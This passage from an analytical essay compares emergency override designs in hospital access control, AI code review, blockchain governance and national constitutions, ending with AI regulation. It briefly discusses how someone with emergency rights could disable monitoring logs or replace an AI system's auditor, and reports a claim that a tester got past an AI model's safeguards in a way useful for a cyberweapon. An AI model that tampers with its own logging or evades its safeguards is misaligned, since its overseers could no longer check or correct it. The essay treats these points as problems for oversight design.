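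Most of the exceptions may have been proper. Patients move between wards, and doctors ask colleagues for advice, so a permission system based on fixed assignments will often refuse people who are doing their jobs. Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis that drew partly on such logs, mainly recommends fitting permissions to the way care proceeds. This would also reduce the number of exceptions, making snoopers easier to find during review.

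Another approach is to demand better evidence of an emergency. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a system in which an emergency request must include live readings from the patient, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The system then releases only a summary relevant to the patient's condition. Faking a drop in blood oxygen takes more effort than typing a false reason, but a patient who has taken an overdose and still has normal readings might not qualify. Muslim and Grégoire tested the design in simulations with synthetic data, so it is not clear how often that would happen.

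#### A company that overrides less often

Exceptions are rare in some systems. At Cloudflare, AI models review proposed changes to the company's code and can block them. If a human reviewer writes "break glass" in a comment, the system approves the change anyway and records the override. Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, engineers used this override 288 times in 48,095 proposed changes, or 0.6 percent. At about nine a day, there were few enough for someone to read each one.

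The 0.6 percent figure is flattering, however, because most changes never needed an override. The system leans toward approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not stop it. The share of blocked changes that engineers forced through would be a better measure, but Cloudflare does not say how many changes the system blocked. Its AI reviewers reported 7,425 critical issues that month, and one critical issue is enough to block a change. If each issue had blocked a different change, engineers would have overridden about 4 percent of the blocks with their 288 overrides. If each blocked change had three critical issues, they would have overridden about 12 percent. Engineers probably also used some overrides to get around outages at the companies that supply the AI models. Overrides were rare, but Cloudflare does not report how many of the 288 changes later caused trouble, so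 it is unclear whether engineers used them well.

### When the user can reach the log

Later review deters misuse only if users cannot disable the monitoring it depends on. Povey faced this problem when he built tudo, a prototype for the Unix operating system. A user with emergency rights might delete the log, kill the monitoring program, or fill the disk so that the monitor cannot write to it. Povey kept the log and the backup copies in an area that only an administrator could open. Tudo automatically ended the emergency session if the monitor stopped, and it aborted the session and undid its changes if the log's storage was nearly full.

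One loophole remained because tudo did not monitor ordinary sessions. A user could loosen the protection on an important file during an emergency session, then exploit the change from an ordinary one. The administrator might reverse the logged change the next day without learning what else had happened.

The trustees would face the same problem if an emergency let one of them alter the AI system's logging or replace its auditor. They could prevent this by keeping the log on a separate machine that someone else controls and by not allowing changes to logging or review under the override.

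Even a secure log deters only people who have something to lose. Povey expected administrators to warn users who abused the system, punish them or take away their privileges. That may deter an employee, but not an intruder who has stolen the employee's password.

### Emergency powers on blockchains

Public blockchains already have the kind of log that Povey wanted. Anyone can read it, and erasing an entry is practically impossible. But the log does little to deter theft, because the thief is often anonymous and nobody can reverse an ordinary payment. Designers therefore put more effort into stopping a theft while it is happening. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, of which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added that ability with fairly small changes.

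Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by scope (how much of the system an intervention affects) and authority (who can trigger it). Their five levels of scope range from the whole network to single accounts.

| Scope | What the intervention affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Everything on the blockchain | Validators halted BNB Chain during a $570 million theft in October 2022 |
| Asset | One currency or token | A board stopped major tokens from leaving Gnosis Chain in November 2025 |
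| Protocol | One application, such as a lending service | Cork's team paused all its remaining markets in May 2025 |
| Module | One function of an application | Elephant Money stopped issuing one of its coins in April 2022 |
| Account | Particular addresses | Flow restricted 1,060 addresses linked to counterfeit tokens in December 2025 |

Authority has three levels: a fixed set of keyholders, a council with a limited mandate, and a vote by the wider community. People can judge the same action differently depending on who authorized it. When the exchange Bybit named VeChain among the blockchains with a hidden ability to freeze funds, VeChain objected that its community had voted for the blocklist in 2019 and that no administrator could use it alone.

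An emergency decision put to a community vote may also depend on a handful of people. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied organizations whose members vote with tokens and can delegate their votes to representatives. In the 52 organizations with usable data, the largest representative held a median of 42 percent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98 percent. In about two-thirds of the organizations whose quorum could be observed, the largest representative could meet the quorum alone, though that would not guarantee winning the vote.

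#### A model of the costs

To compare arrangements, Elem and Talmon add up their expected costs:

expected cost = C + Σ Pr(h) × [T × D(h) + B].

C is the burden that the emergency power places on users even if nobody ever invokes it, because they must trust whoever holds it. Pr(h) is the probability of an attack of type h, D(h) is the amount that attack drains per minute, T is the number of minutes needed to contain it, and B is the disruption the intervention causes everybody else. The sum runs over all types of attack.

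Suppose an application holds $200 million and has a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. A few keyholders can stop the attack in 30 minutes, while a council needs 75. The extra 45 minutes would cost $45 million in an attack, or an average of $900,000 a year. If both arrangements cause the same disruption, giving the power to the keyholders is worthwhile only if the additional distrust costs users less than $900,000 a year.

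The formula works less well for slow procedures. For a three-day vote, it gives a loss of $4.3 billion from an application that holds only $200 million. The attacker would have taken all the money after 200 minutes, so even a four-hour vote would come too late to save any of it. The speed of the procedure also makes no difference when a thief takes everything in a single transaction.

Elem and Talmon say that C and B are better for structuring a decision than for precise estimates, but they suggest calculating C as the project's market value times a discount for centralization times (1 − s), where s is the tone of community discussion from −1 to 1. A project worth $1 billion with a 1 percent discount would have a cost of $8 million if s were 0.2 and $12 million if it were −0.2. Across 271 posts about emergency interventions, the average tone was 0.028, close to neutral. The formula already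 assumes that popular support lowers the cost, though Elem and Talmon take their data as confirming it. The tone of a post also does not measure whether anybody paid less for a token.

#### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 104 in which an emergency power could not have helped, such as frauds by a project's own founders and the collapse of the exchange FTX. The other 601 caused $9.6 billion in losses. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of these (22 percent), which accounted for 78 percent of the losses. The detailed comparisons use 52 cases for which they could verify the timing and outcome.

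| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Keyholders were fastest, as expected, but had the lowest success rate. This does not show that slower is better, because most of the votes concerned the recovery of money that somebody had already frozen. On Gnosis Chain, for example, a change that recovered $9.4 million took about 30 days to carry out, but the thief could not move the money in the meantime. There were also only nine council cases, so a single one can shift the average by up to 11 percentage points. Keyholders may also have faced more attacks that were over before anyone could respond.

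Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses, averaging more than $150 million each, compared with about $3.5 million for each of the others. An emergency power can therefore seem pointless for years until a single large incident justifies having it. Elem and Talmon describe the losses with a power law, a curve in which a few huge events dominate the total. The test they report has a p-value below 0.001, which would usually count against that curve, but the raw totals still show that the losses were concentrated in a few incidents.

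They also compared interventions limited to one account or function with interventions covering a whole application or network. The narrow ones were slightly more successful on average, at 43.5 percent against 40.4 percent, with medians of 25.8 and 10 percent. They were also slightly faster, taking a median of 90 minutes against 114. This is encouraging because narrow interventions should disturb fewer bystanders, but Elem and Talmon did not measure the disturbance and used the breadth of the intervention as a stand-in.

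The choice of scope was also not random. People can freeze an account only if they know which one to freeze, and attacks where they know this may be easier to contain anyway. A narrow intervention can also fail. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the money still escaped because the attacker had signed permissions that let another address move it.

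A theft from the exchange Balancer that same month provides a closer comparison. Balancer had given its pools of money a pause function that expired after a fixed time, so that users would not have to trust anyone with it indefinitely. The attack succeeded in the older pools, where the function had expired. In newer pools it still worked, and the team used it to contain the loss. Since the attacker used the same kind of exploit on both groups of pools, the difference in outcome is better evidence for the value of a pause than the averages.

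The biggest gap in the data is how often people abuse emergency powers. Elem and Talmon started from a list of thefts and technical failures, which can help estimate how much these powers save. But the list would probably omit a case in which an emergency council froze an innocent user's money for political reasons. It also has little information about money recovered by other means. After a thief drained $197 million from the lending service Euler in 2023, negotiation did more to recover the money than anything Euler's voters could do on the blockchain.

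### The emergency vote that emptied Beanstalk

Liqwid, another lending service, lets its core team halt part of its trading within 5 to 15 minutes with a single signature. Beanstalk's emergency power could also carry out changes, and a thief used it in April 2022.

Beanstalk was an application on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited money received votes in proportion to their deposits. Voting on an ordinary proposal lasted about seven days, and the proposal needed more than half of the votes. An emergency route allowed a proposal to take effect immediately if it had been public for 24 hours and had two-thirds of the votes, and nobody had to declare an emergency or give a reason.

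On April 16 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's deposits, along with another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. Lenders ask for no collateral because the whole transaction is void if the borrower fails to repay. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, received more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the deposits and repaid the loans, all in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

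The emergency procedure required two-thirds of the votes instead of the ordinary half, but it was easier to attack because the attacker needed the votes only for an instant. Under the ordinary procedure, voting had to close before anyone could carry out the proposal, so a loan that lasted for one transaction would have been useless. Few lenders would let an anonymous stranger hold $1 billion for days without collateral, but the attacker could borrow it for one transaction at a fee of less than a tenth of a percent.

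The 24-hour delay did not help much because it came before the vote, when the proposal had almost no support and there was little sign that it would pass. If the delay had come between approval and execution, depositors would have seen that a proposal to take their money had passed, and could have withdrawn it or called for a shutdown. Beanstalk could also have counted only votes held since before the proposal appeared, which would have excluded the borrowed votes.

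A thief used an emergency vote to steal from Beanstalk, and the team then switched the application off. Elem and Talmon classify the team's response as an emergency shutdown by keyholders. They leave out the emergency vote because their classification covers only responses to attacks.

If Beanstalk's emergency route had permitted only a pause, the attacker could have used the same loans to interrupt the system but not to empty it. However, a pause cannot return stolen property. After the Balancer theft, which included StakeWise tokens, a seven-member emergency group at StakeWise recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in the thief's account and issuing replacements to an account that StakeWise's community controlled. The same power would have let the group take any user's tokens, and StakeWise later started a vote to give up that power.

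### Freezing first and voting later on Sui

A theft on the Sui blockchain in May 2025 shows how a community can separate the two powers. A thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The validators, who process Sui's transactions, began refusing transactions from two of the thief's addresses. This trapped $162 million, but the thief had already moved the rest out of reach.

The freeze was easier to achieve than a rule change because it needed only a blocking minority. Validators on Sui have voting power in proportion to the Sui currency staked with them, and a transaction needs support from validators holding more than two-thirds of the voting power. Validators with just over a third can therefore block a transaction by withholding their support. They cannot take the money that way, and if they had frozen the wrong accounts, they could have resumed processing with the balances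 intact.

Returning the money, however, meant moving funds without the account holder's signature. Cetus asked for a community vote on a change to Sui's software that would allow this for the frozen funds. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, abstained to stay neutral. The vote closed about a week after the theft, with 90.9 percent of the stake in favor.

Unlike Beanstalk's voters, Sui's had several days to consider the proposal, and the delay was safe because the thief could not move the money in the meantime. Validators had imposed the freeze without similar deliberation or a vote. They decided whose transactions to refuse, and a user they wrongly suspected would have had to persuade them to stop. The vote also set a precedent for moving money out of an account without its holder's consent if a large enough share of the stake agrees. Elem and Talmon count the case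 as a success for voting, with a score of 73 percent, but that is about the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen before the vote.

The recovered $162 million went into an account jointly controlled by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec, to be distributed to the victims. Each payment needed signatures from four of the six keyholders, so any three could block it.

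## Who may start, extend and end an emergency

On Sui, freezing the stolen money took fewer votes than moving it. Constitutions can also vary the approval threshold over the course of an emergency. For example, a president might start one alone, but need a majority of parliament to extend it and a larger majority to extend it again.

The argument for bypassing parliament is strongest at the start of an emergency, when there may be no time for parliament to meet. Once it can meet, lack of time no longer justifies extending the emergency without its approval. Someone must also be able to end an emergency once its cause has passed, and the person using the powers is a poor choice for that job.

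Most constitutions regulate the start of an emergency more than its end. According to surveys in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, 81 percent of emergency constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency in 2017, up from 59 percent in 1950. About 56 percent required someone else to approve the declaration, but only 36 percent set a time limit and made extensions depend on parliament. Just 15 percent banned dissolving parliament during an emergency. German presidents were able to escape the Reichstag's check on Article 48 by dissolving it.

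### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls governed the Roman Republic for a year at a time. In a crisis the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator, who took command for up to six months. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, highlights the rules that the appointing consul could not choose himself and that nobody could renew the term.

The consuls therefore lost power when they started an emergency, which gave them a reason to resist an unnecessary one. The emergency ended without a vote, so a dictator could not stay on by bribing or frightening the Senate into an extension. The Senate also controlled his money, and he could not launch an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and finds that none overstayed his term or named another dictator at the end of it.

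Later Romans broke the rule when they had the armies to do so. The dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after his troops had taken Rome, and held it without the six-month limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Ackerman does not want to copy the Roman system, because a modern country with a Churchill in office would be foolish to replace him during a war. The danger may also outlast a fixed end date. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, plus a single extension of up to 60 days if a majority of the lower house agrees. Ackerman calls this an invitation to lawlessness, since a government that still faces the danger will be tempted to ignore the law.

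In 2021 the Polish government found a legal way around the limit. That September, when Belarus was steering migrants across the border, it declared an emergency there and later used its one extension. As the extension ran out, parliament passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep outsiders away from the border, and the restrictions lasted until the following summer.

### Raising the threshold for each extension

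Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator", designed for terrorist attacks rather than for wars that threaten a country's survival. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

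The table applies these percentages to the nine trustees, with the same assumed one-in-ten chance that each is unreachable or refuses everything.

| Extension | Votes needed | Trustees who can end it | Chance that it fails for lack of available votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (majority) | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Second (60 percent) | 6 | 4 | 1 in 120 |
| Third (70 percent) | 7 | 3 | 1 in 19 |
| Later ones (80 percent) | 8 | 2 | 1 in 4 |

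Boards usually try to avoid deadlock, but Ackerman uses it to end emergencies. This also makes emergency powers harder to extend the longer a real emergency lasts. He accepts this because he expects an overwhelming majority to keep voting to extend them if the attacks continue.

He also expects the later votes to affect how a government behaves from the beginning. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers gently. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote yes after the attack, then vote no a few months later and say they have already done their part.

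The same pressure gives the government a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. He would also close the loophole of letting an emergency lapse and then declaring a new one. If the old emergency had reached the 80 percent stage, a new one would also need 80 percent, and the requirement would fall by only one step every two months.

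#### South Africa's two-step version

South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after years of emergency rule under apartheid, requires a larger majority to extend an emergency after the first extension. Under section 37, a declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension takes a majority of all members, 201 of 400, and each later one takes 60 percent, or 240. No extension may exceed three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote. Courts may rule on whether the declaration and its extensions are valid.

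Ackerman calls this a breakthrough, but he worried in 2004 that one party could meet the 60 percent requirement alone. The African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999 and stayed above the required 240 until the 2019 election. With 159 seats since 2024, it would need other parties even for the first extension. Changes in the party system have made section 37 a much stronger check, although its text is the same.

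No government has yet had to seek those votes. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, South Africa's government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and did so for more than two years. The government used it to confine people to their homes and to ban sales of alcohol and tobacco. Section 37 might have allowed harsher measures, such as suspending some constitutional rights, but the government evidently did not think it needed them. A strict rule for extending one kind of emergency has little effect if the government can get most of the same powers under another law with looser rules.

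#### Would the escalator have stopped Turkey's emergency?

Turkey declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, and its parliament extended it seven times by simple majority. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes mass purges of the civil service and courts during the two-year emergency, along with a constitutional overhaul that gave the president sweeping powers. Voters approved the overhaul in an April 2017 referendum, while the emergency was still in force.

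Turkey's governing party and its nationalist allies held about 65 percent of the seats. Under Ackerman's escalator they would have needed 70 percent by around the end of 2016, so the emergency would probably have lapsed before the referendum. But the constitution let 60 percent of parliament put an amendment to the voters, so the same parties could have proposed abolishing the escalator. An extension threshold gives limited protection if it is higher than the threshold for changing the rule that sets it.

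### How South Korea's assembly ended martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. He must lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members (at least 151 of 300) demand this, and the demand does not need his signature.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on December 3, 2024, although there was no war. He complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, was impeaching his officials and cutting his budget, so he was in effect treating deadlock as an emergency. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the assembly's.

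Lawmakers had to get past heavily armed soldiers and police to reach the chamber (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The cabinet lifted it at about 4:30 a.m. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the outcome partly to the crowds outside, the parliamentary staff, and hesitation within the security forces.

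The rule favored the assembly, but it still gave Yoon a reason to block the doors. An absent member had the same effect as one who voted to keep martial law. If soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members, the motion would have failed with no votes against it. If martial law had instead expired after 24 hours unless the assembly approved it, blocking the doors would have ended martial law. But an enemy could then also end a justified emergency by keeping the members from meeting.

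The cabinet's check on starting the emergency had already failed. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, but several testified that he only told them what he had decided, and he called nine others too late or not at all. In a final ruling in July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and related offenses, including falsifying the official proclamation and resisting arrest. In May 2026 an appeals court sentenced Han Duck-soo, the prime minister, to 15 years for his part, which included giving the declaration procedural legitimacy (*Appeals court cuts ex-PM's sentence to 15 years*, The Korea Times, 2026).

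The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion, and he appealed. Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports the judge's finding that Yoon had tried to seize the assembly and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time.

In October 2024, two months before Yoon declared martial law, South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang. In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced him on December 4, 2026 to 23 years for ordering the operation, down from 30. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) says that the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had retaliated, an independent arbiter checking for an armed conflict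 might have found a real one.

These sentences are far harsher than Poniński's banishment, but the courts could impose them only because martial law had failed. Yoon's successors might reasonably expect prison if an attempt at martial law collapses after six hours, as his did, but they have less to fear from the courts if it succeeds.

### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

An American president can also start an emergency alone, but Congress needs far more than a majority to end it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. A declaration lets the president use powers in more than a hundred other statutes, and it expires after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

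The act originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure that the president can sign or veto. Congress amended the act to comply in 1985, and ending an emergency against the president's wishes has since required two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

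President Trump tested this rule in February 2019, after the government shutdown failed to get him the money he wanted for a border wall. He declared a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (quoted in Weitzman, 2021), and later used the emergency to take $3.6 billion from military construction projects. At the announcement he told reporters, "I didn't need to do this", explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

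The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Under the original act, those votes would have ended it after one month. Trump vetoed the measure. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. A second attempt that autumn also failed, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, in January 2021.

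This is one of the clearest examples of how a threshold can change an outcome. But the senators knew a veto was coming, and a few might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

If every senator votes, 34 are enough to sustain a veto. The president and 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going even if the other 66 senators and the entire House want it to end.

| Place | Who starts it | What keeps it going | Smallest group that can keep it going |
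|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | A consul, at the Senate's request | Nothing after six months | None |
| South Africa | The president | A majority vote, then 60 percent every three months | 240 of 400 members, from the second extension |
| South Korea | The president, after cabinet deliberation | The absence of a majority against it | The president and 150 of 300 members |
| United States | The president | A yearly notice from the president | The president and 34 of 100 senators |

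Congress could solve the problem without defying *Chadha* by making emergencies expire unless it votes to extend them. Senator Mike Lee proposed a 30-day limit of this kind in 2019, but it did not become law. The president can veto any such bill, just as the president can veto a resolution to end an emergency.

### Whether rules can bind an emergency at all

All these designs assume that leaders will follow emergency rules. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who wrote a legal opinion on Article 48 in 1930, thought that no rule could ultimately control an emergency. Lawmakers cannot list every danger in advance, so somebody has to judge whether an emergency exists and what it requires. Ackerman quotes Schmitt's best-known sentence, from *Political Theology* (1922): "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." For Schmitt, whoever makes the final decision holds supreme power, regardless of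 the constitution.

Several people can share the decisions about an emergency, although Schmitt was right that a rule cannot apply itself. In Rome the Senate asked for a dictator, a consul chose him, and his term expired after a fixed period. In South Korea, Yoon decided that there was an emergency, and 190 lawmakers overruled him.

Schmitt could reply that when two authorities disagree, the one that the soldiers obey is sovereign. Part of what happened in Seoul supports this. But soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey, and a rule can help them because it is much easier to tell whether 151 members have voted than whether the nation is in danger.

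#### Planning for a temporary dictatorship

Clinton Rossiter took the need for emergency power as seriously as Schmitt did, but thought democracies could contain it. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he studied Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He concluded that democracies had always concentrated power in grave crises, and would do better to plan for this than to improvise. He set several conditions, including that the people who would hold the power should not decide when it starts or ends, and that nobody should start an emergency without providing for its end.

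Weimar Germany broke the first two conditions because the president could declare an emergency and dissolve the parliament that tried to end it. The American system also breaks them, unless two-thirds of Congress objects.

The main weakness in Rossiter's argument is that Britain and the United States may have returned to normal after their wars because of their political habits, not their emergency rules. A country without those habits could adopt all his conditions and still have nobody to enforce them.

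#### Giving the minority a veto

Ackerman would rely on the legislative minority to enforce the definition of an emergency. He agrees with the skeptics that a written definition does little by itself, because a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch it. But when the president must come back for more votes, the definition gives doubtful legislators a reason to say no.

One objection is that frightened legislators will vote to continue an emergency. The Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by 98 votes to 1. Ackerman concedes that legislators would do so in the first vote but is counting on more resistance in later ones. He cites a civil liberties group's scorecard on which 176 members of the House at the time took the group's side on at least 60 percent of 15 issues. If an extension needed 60 percent of the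 House, 175 members could block it. This supports Ackerman's case, but votes on ordinary bills are weak evidence of how members would vote after a second attack.

He would also enact the American version as a statute, which a later Congress and president could repeal by the ordinary procedure. They would have to repeal it openly, but that might not deter a popular government.

#### Breaking the law openly

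Oren Gross, a law professor, worries that emergency rules will change the ordinary law. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. President Ford symbolically rescinded the order behind the policy in 1976, and Congress compensated survivors in 1988, but the precedent still formally stood when Ackerman wrote, and the court did not repudiate it until 2018.

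Gross therefore argues that in an extreme crisis, officials should break the law openly rather than stretch it. Courts would then not have to pretend that the officials' actions were legal. The officials must admit what they did and let the public either approve it, for example through a law that protects them from liability, or leave them to face trial. Since they could not be sure of approval, they would break the law only when the need was overwhelming.

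Gross's model resembles Povey's optimistic security, in which users of a computer system act first and an administrator reviews the action later. It depends on the similar assumptions that officials are mostly trustworthy and that the public is still free to judge them. Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue will create more panic and use it to stay in power. The model also has no approval threshold and no deadline for the public's verdict, so officials can postpone judgment by prolonging the crisis.

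South Korea's courts did judge Yoon afterward, as Gross would want, but they did so after an ordinary legal limit had stopped him.

#### Relying on politics instead of law

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, think that legal limits on the executive matter much less than lawyers suppose. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts defer to the president in a crisis because they lack the information and speed to second-guess him. In their view, politics restrains presidents instead, because a president who wants to win elections, keep allies and get cooperation has to persuade people that he is using his powers well. Legal limits may do little except delay him when speed is vital.

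The history of the National Emergencies Act supports their view. The Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress ignored this requirement without consequence. Trump's opponents had enough votes to condemn the 2019 emergency but not to stop it. Voters eventually replaced him.

But the same case counts against them. Political opposition was strong enough to produce majorities in both chambers, and the legal threshold determined whether those majorities could end the emergency. In South Korea, a similar degree of opposition succeeded within hours because 151 votes were enough.

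Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive about rules that require a judgment of danger or necessity, because judges and legislators tend to defer on such questions. Rules that specify a date, a number of votes or a person who may not hold the power leave less room for deference. Governments can still look for a way around them, as Poland's did.

### What comparisons across countries show

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a normal year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend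 a good deal on details of the method.

In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney add that 86 percent of democracies collapsed after an emergency coincided with a significant decline in democracy. But decline is dangerous without an emergency too. Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in 2021 that only about one in five democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

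Cause and effect are harder to establish. An emergency can weaken a democracy by giving its leader more power, but a leader who already intends to weaken it may declare an emergency as a convenient first step. A war or attempted coup could also cause both the emergency and the democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for factors such as economic development and inequality, but they cannot measure a leader's intentions. Their comparison of an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom as well as a danger, fairly describes what the data can support.

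The Israel Democracy Institute's study is limited in a different way, because the five countries it selected had all suffered democratic decline. It can describe how leaders used emergencies but not how often emergencies do harm. The study acknowledges that many democracies have remained intact through emergencies.

#### Using natural disasters to separate cause from effect

Natural disasters are useful for studying this problem because politicians do not cause them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, examined disasters from 1990 to 2011, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily a government could declare an emergency, and separately on how much power it gained by doing so. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected.

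Ease of declaration had no clear relationship with deaths, but the powers did. In their equation,

ln(deaths) = 0.807 × powers score + other factors.

A constitution one standard deviation more generous on the powers score (0.183 points) was associated with about 16 percent more deaths, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 29 percent. Most of this association came from constitutions that let governments suspend rights.

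Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power rather than to save lives. They also checked for reverse causation, since countries with frequent disasters might write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions. They found almost no relationship between how many people disasters affected and how permissive the constitution was, and they interpret their estimates as causal.

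That seems too confident. Badly run states might both write sweeping emergency powers and handle disasters poorly, and the study's adjustments for income, type of government and region may not capture this. The study also found no significant difference in deaths between disasters in which the government declared an emergency and those in which it did not. We would expect a difference if misuse of declared emergencies were causing the deaths, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. It is safer to conclude that the study found no sign that broader powers save lives.

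The study's abstract says that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare. Its main table only weakly supports this, because neither of the two human rights scores has a statistically significant link with ease of declaration, alone or combined with the size of the disaster.

*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* addresses reverse causation differently, using 147 constitutions of democracies since 1816. It predicts the strength of a constitution's emergency powers from how specific the constitution is, assuming that specificity affects conflict only through those powers. It finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict, much as the court found Yoon had tried to do. The assumption is debatable, because countries with violent histories might write more detailed constitutions.

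Emergency powers may also be blamed for damage that has other causes. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could damage a democracy and tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the growth of the state's security apparatus and the rise of populist politics.

#### How often governments break their own emergency rules

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13 percent, as unlawful. Declarations that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters, and autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Countries whose constitutions listed more conditions that could justify an emergency also broke the rules more often. This is surprising because a longer list gives a government more lawful options.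 Perhaps governments that want a long list are also less inclined to respect limits.

The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the rule of law was stronger or emergency provisions were more permissive. Democracies may have had more rules to break, or courts and journalists better able to expose a breach. Neither explanation accounts for the higher risk under permissive provisions, which should have made it easier for a government to stay within the law.

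## Emergency powers in the rules for AI

Legislators in the United States and Europe are now writing emergency rules for AI. These rules contain three kinds of powers. An order to stop requires a company to switch off all or part of an AI system. A permission to skip approval lets someone use a system before the usual checks are complete. An order to change requires a company to alter the system or the terms on which people may use it. An official who held all three powers over the nine trustees could turn off their system, excuse it from a safety test, or have a safeguard removed without any trustee's vote.

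Most of the recent proposals are about stopping, and the American government has already found a way to do that under older laws.

### The export order of June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from all users worldwide (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

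The department most likely relied on export control law, which lets it impose a license requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to a frontier AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law has not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

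The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed only a few minor software flaws, that the government already knew of them, and that other public models could find them too. The order took effect without needing an independent arbiter to decide between these accounts.

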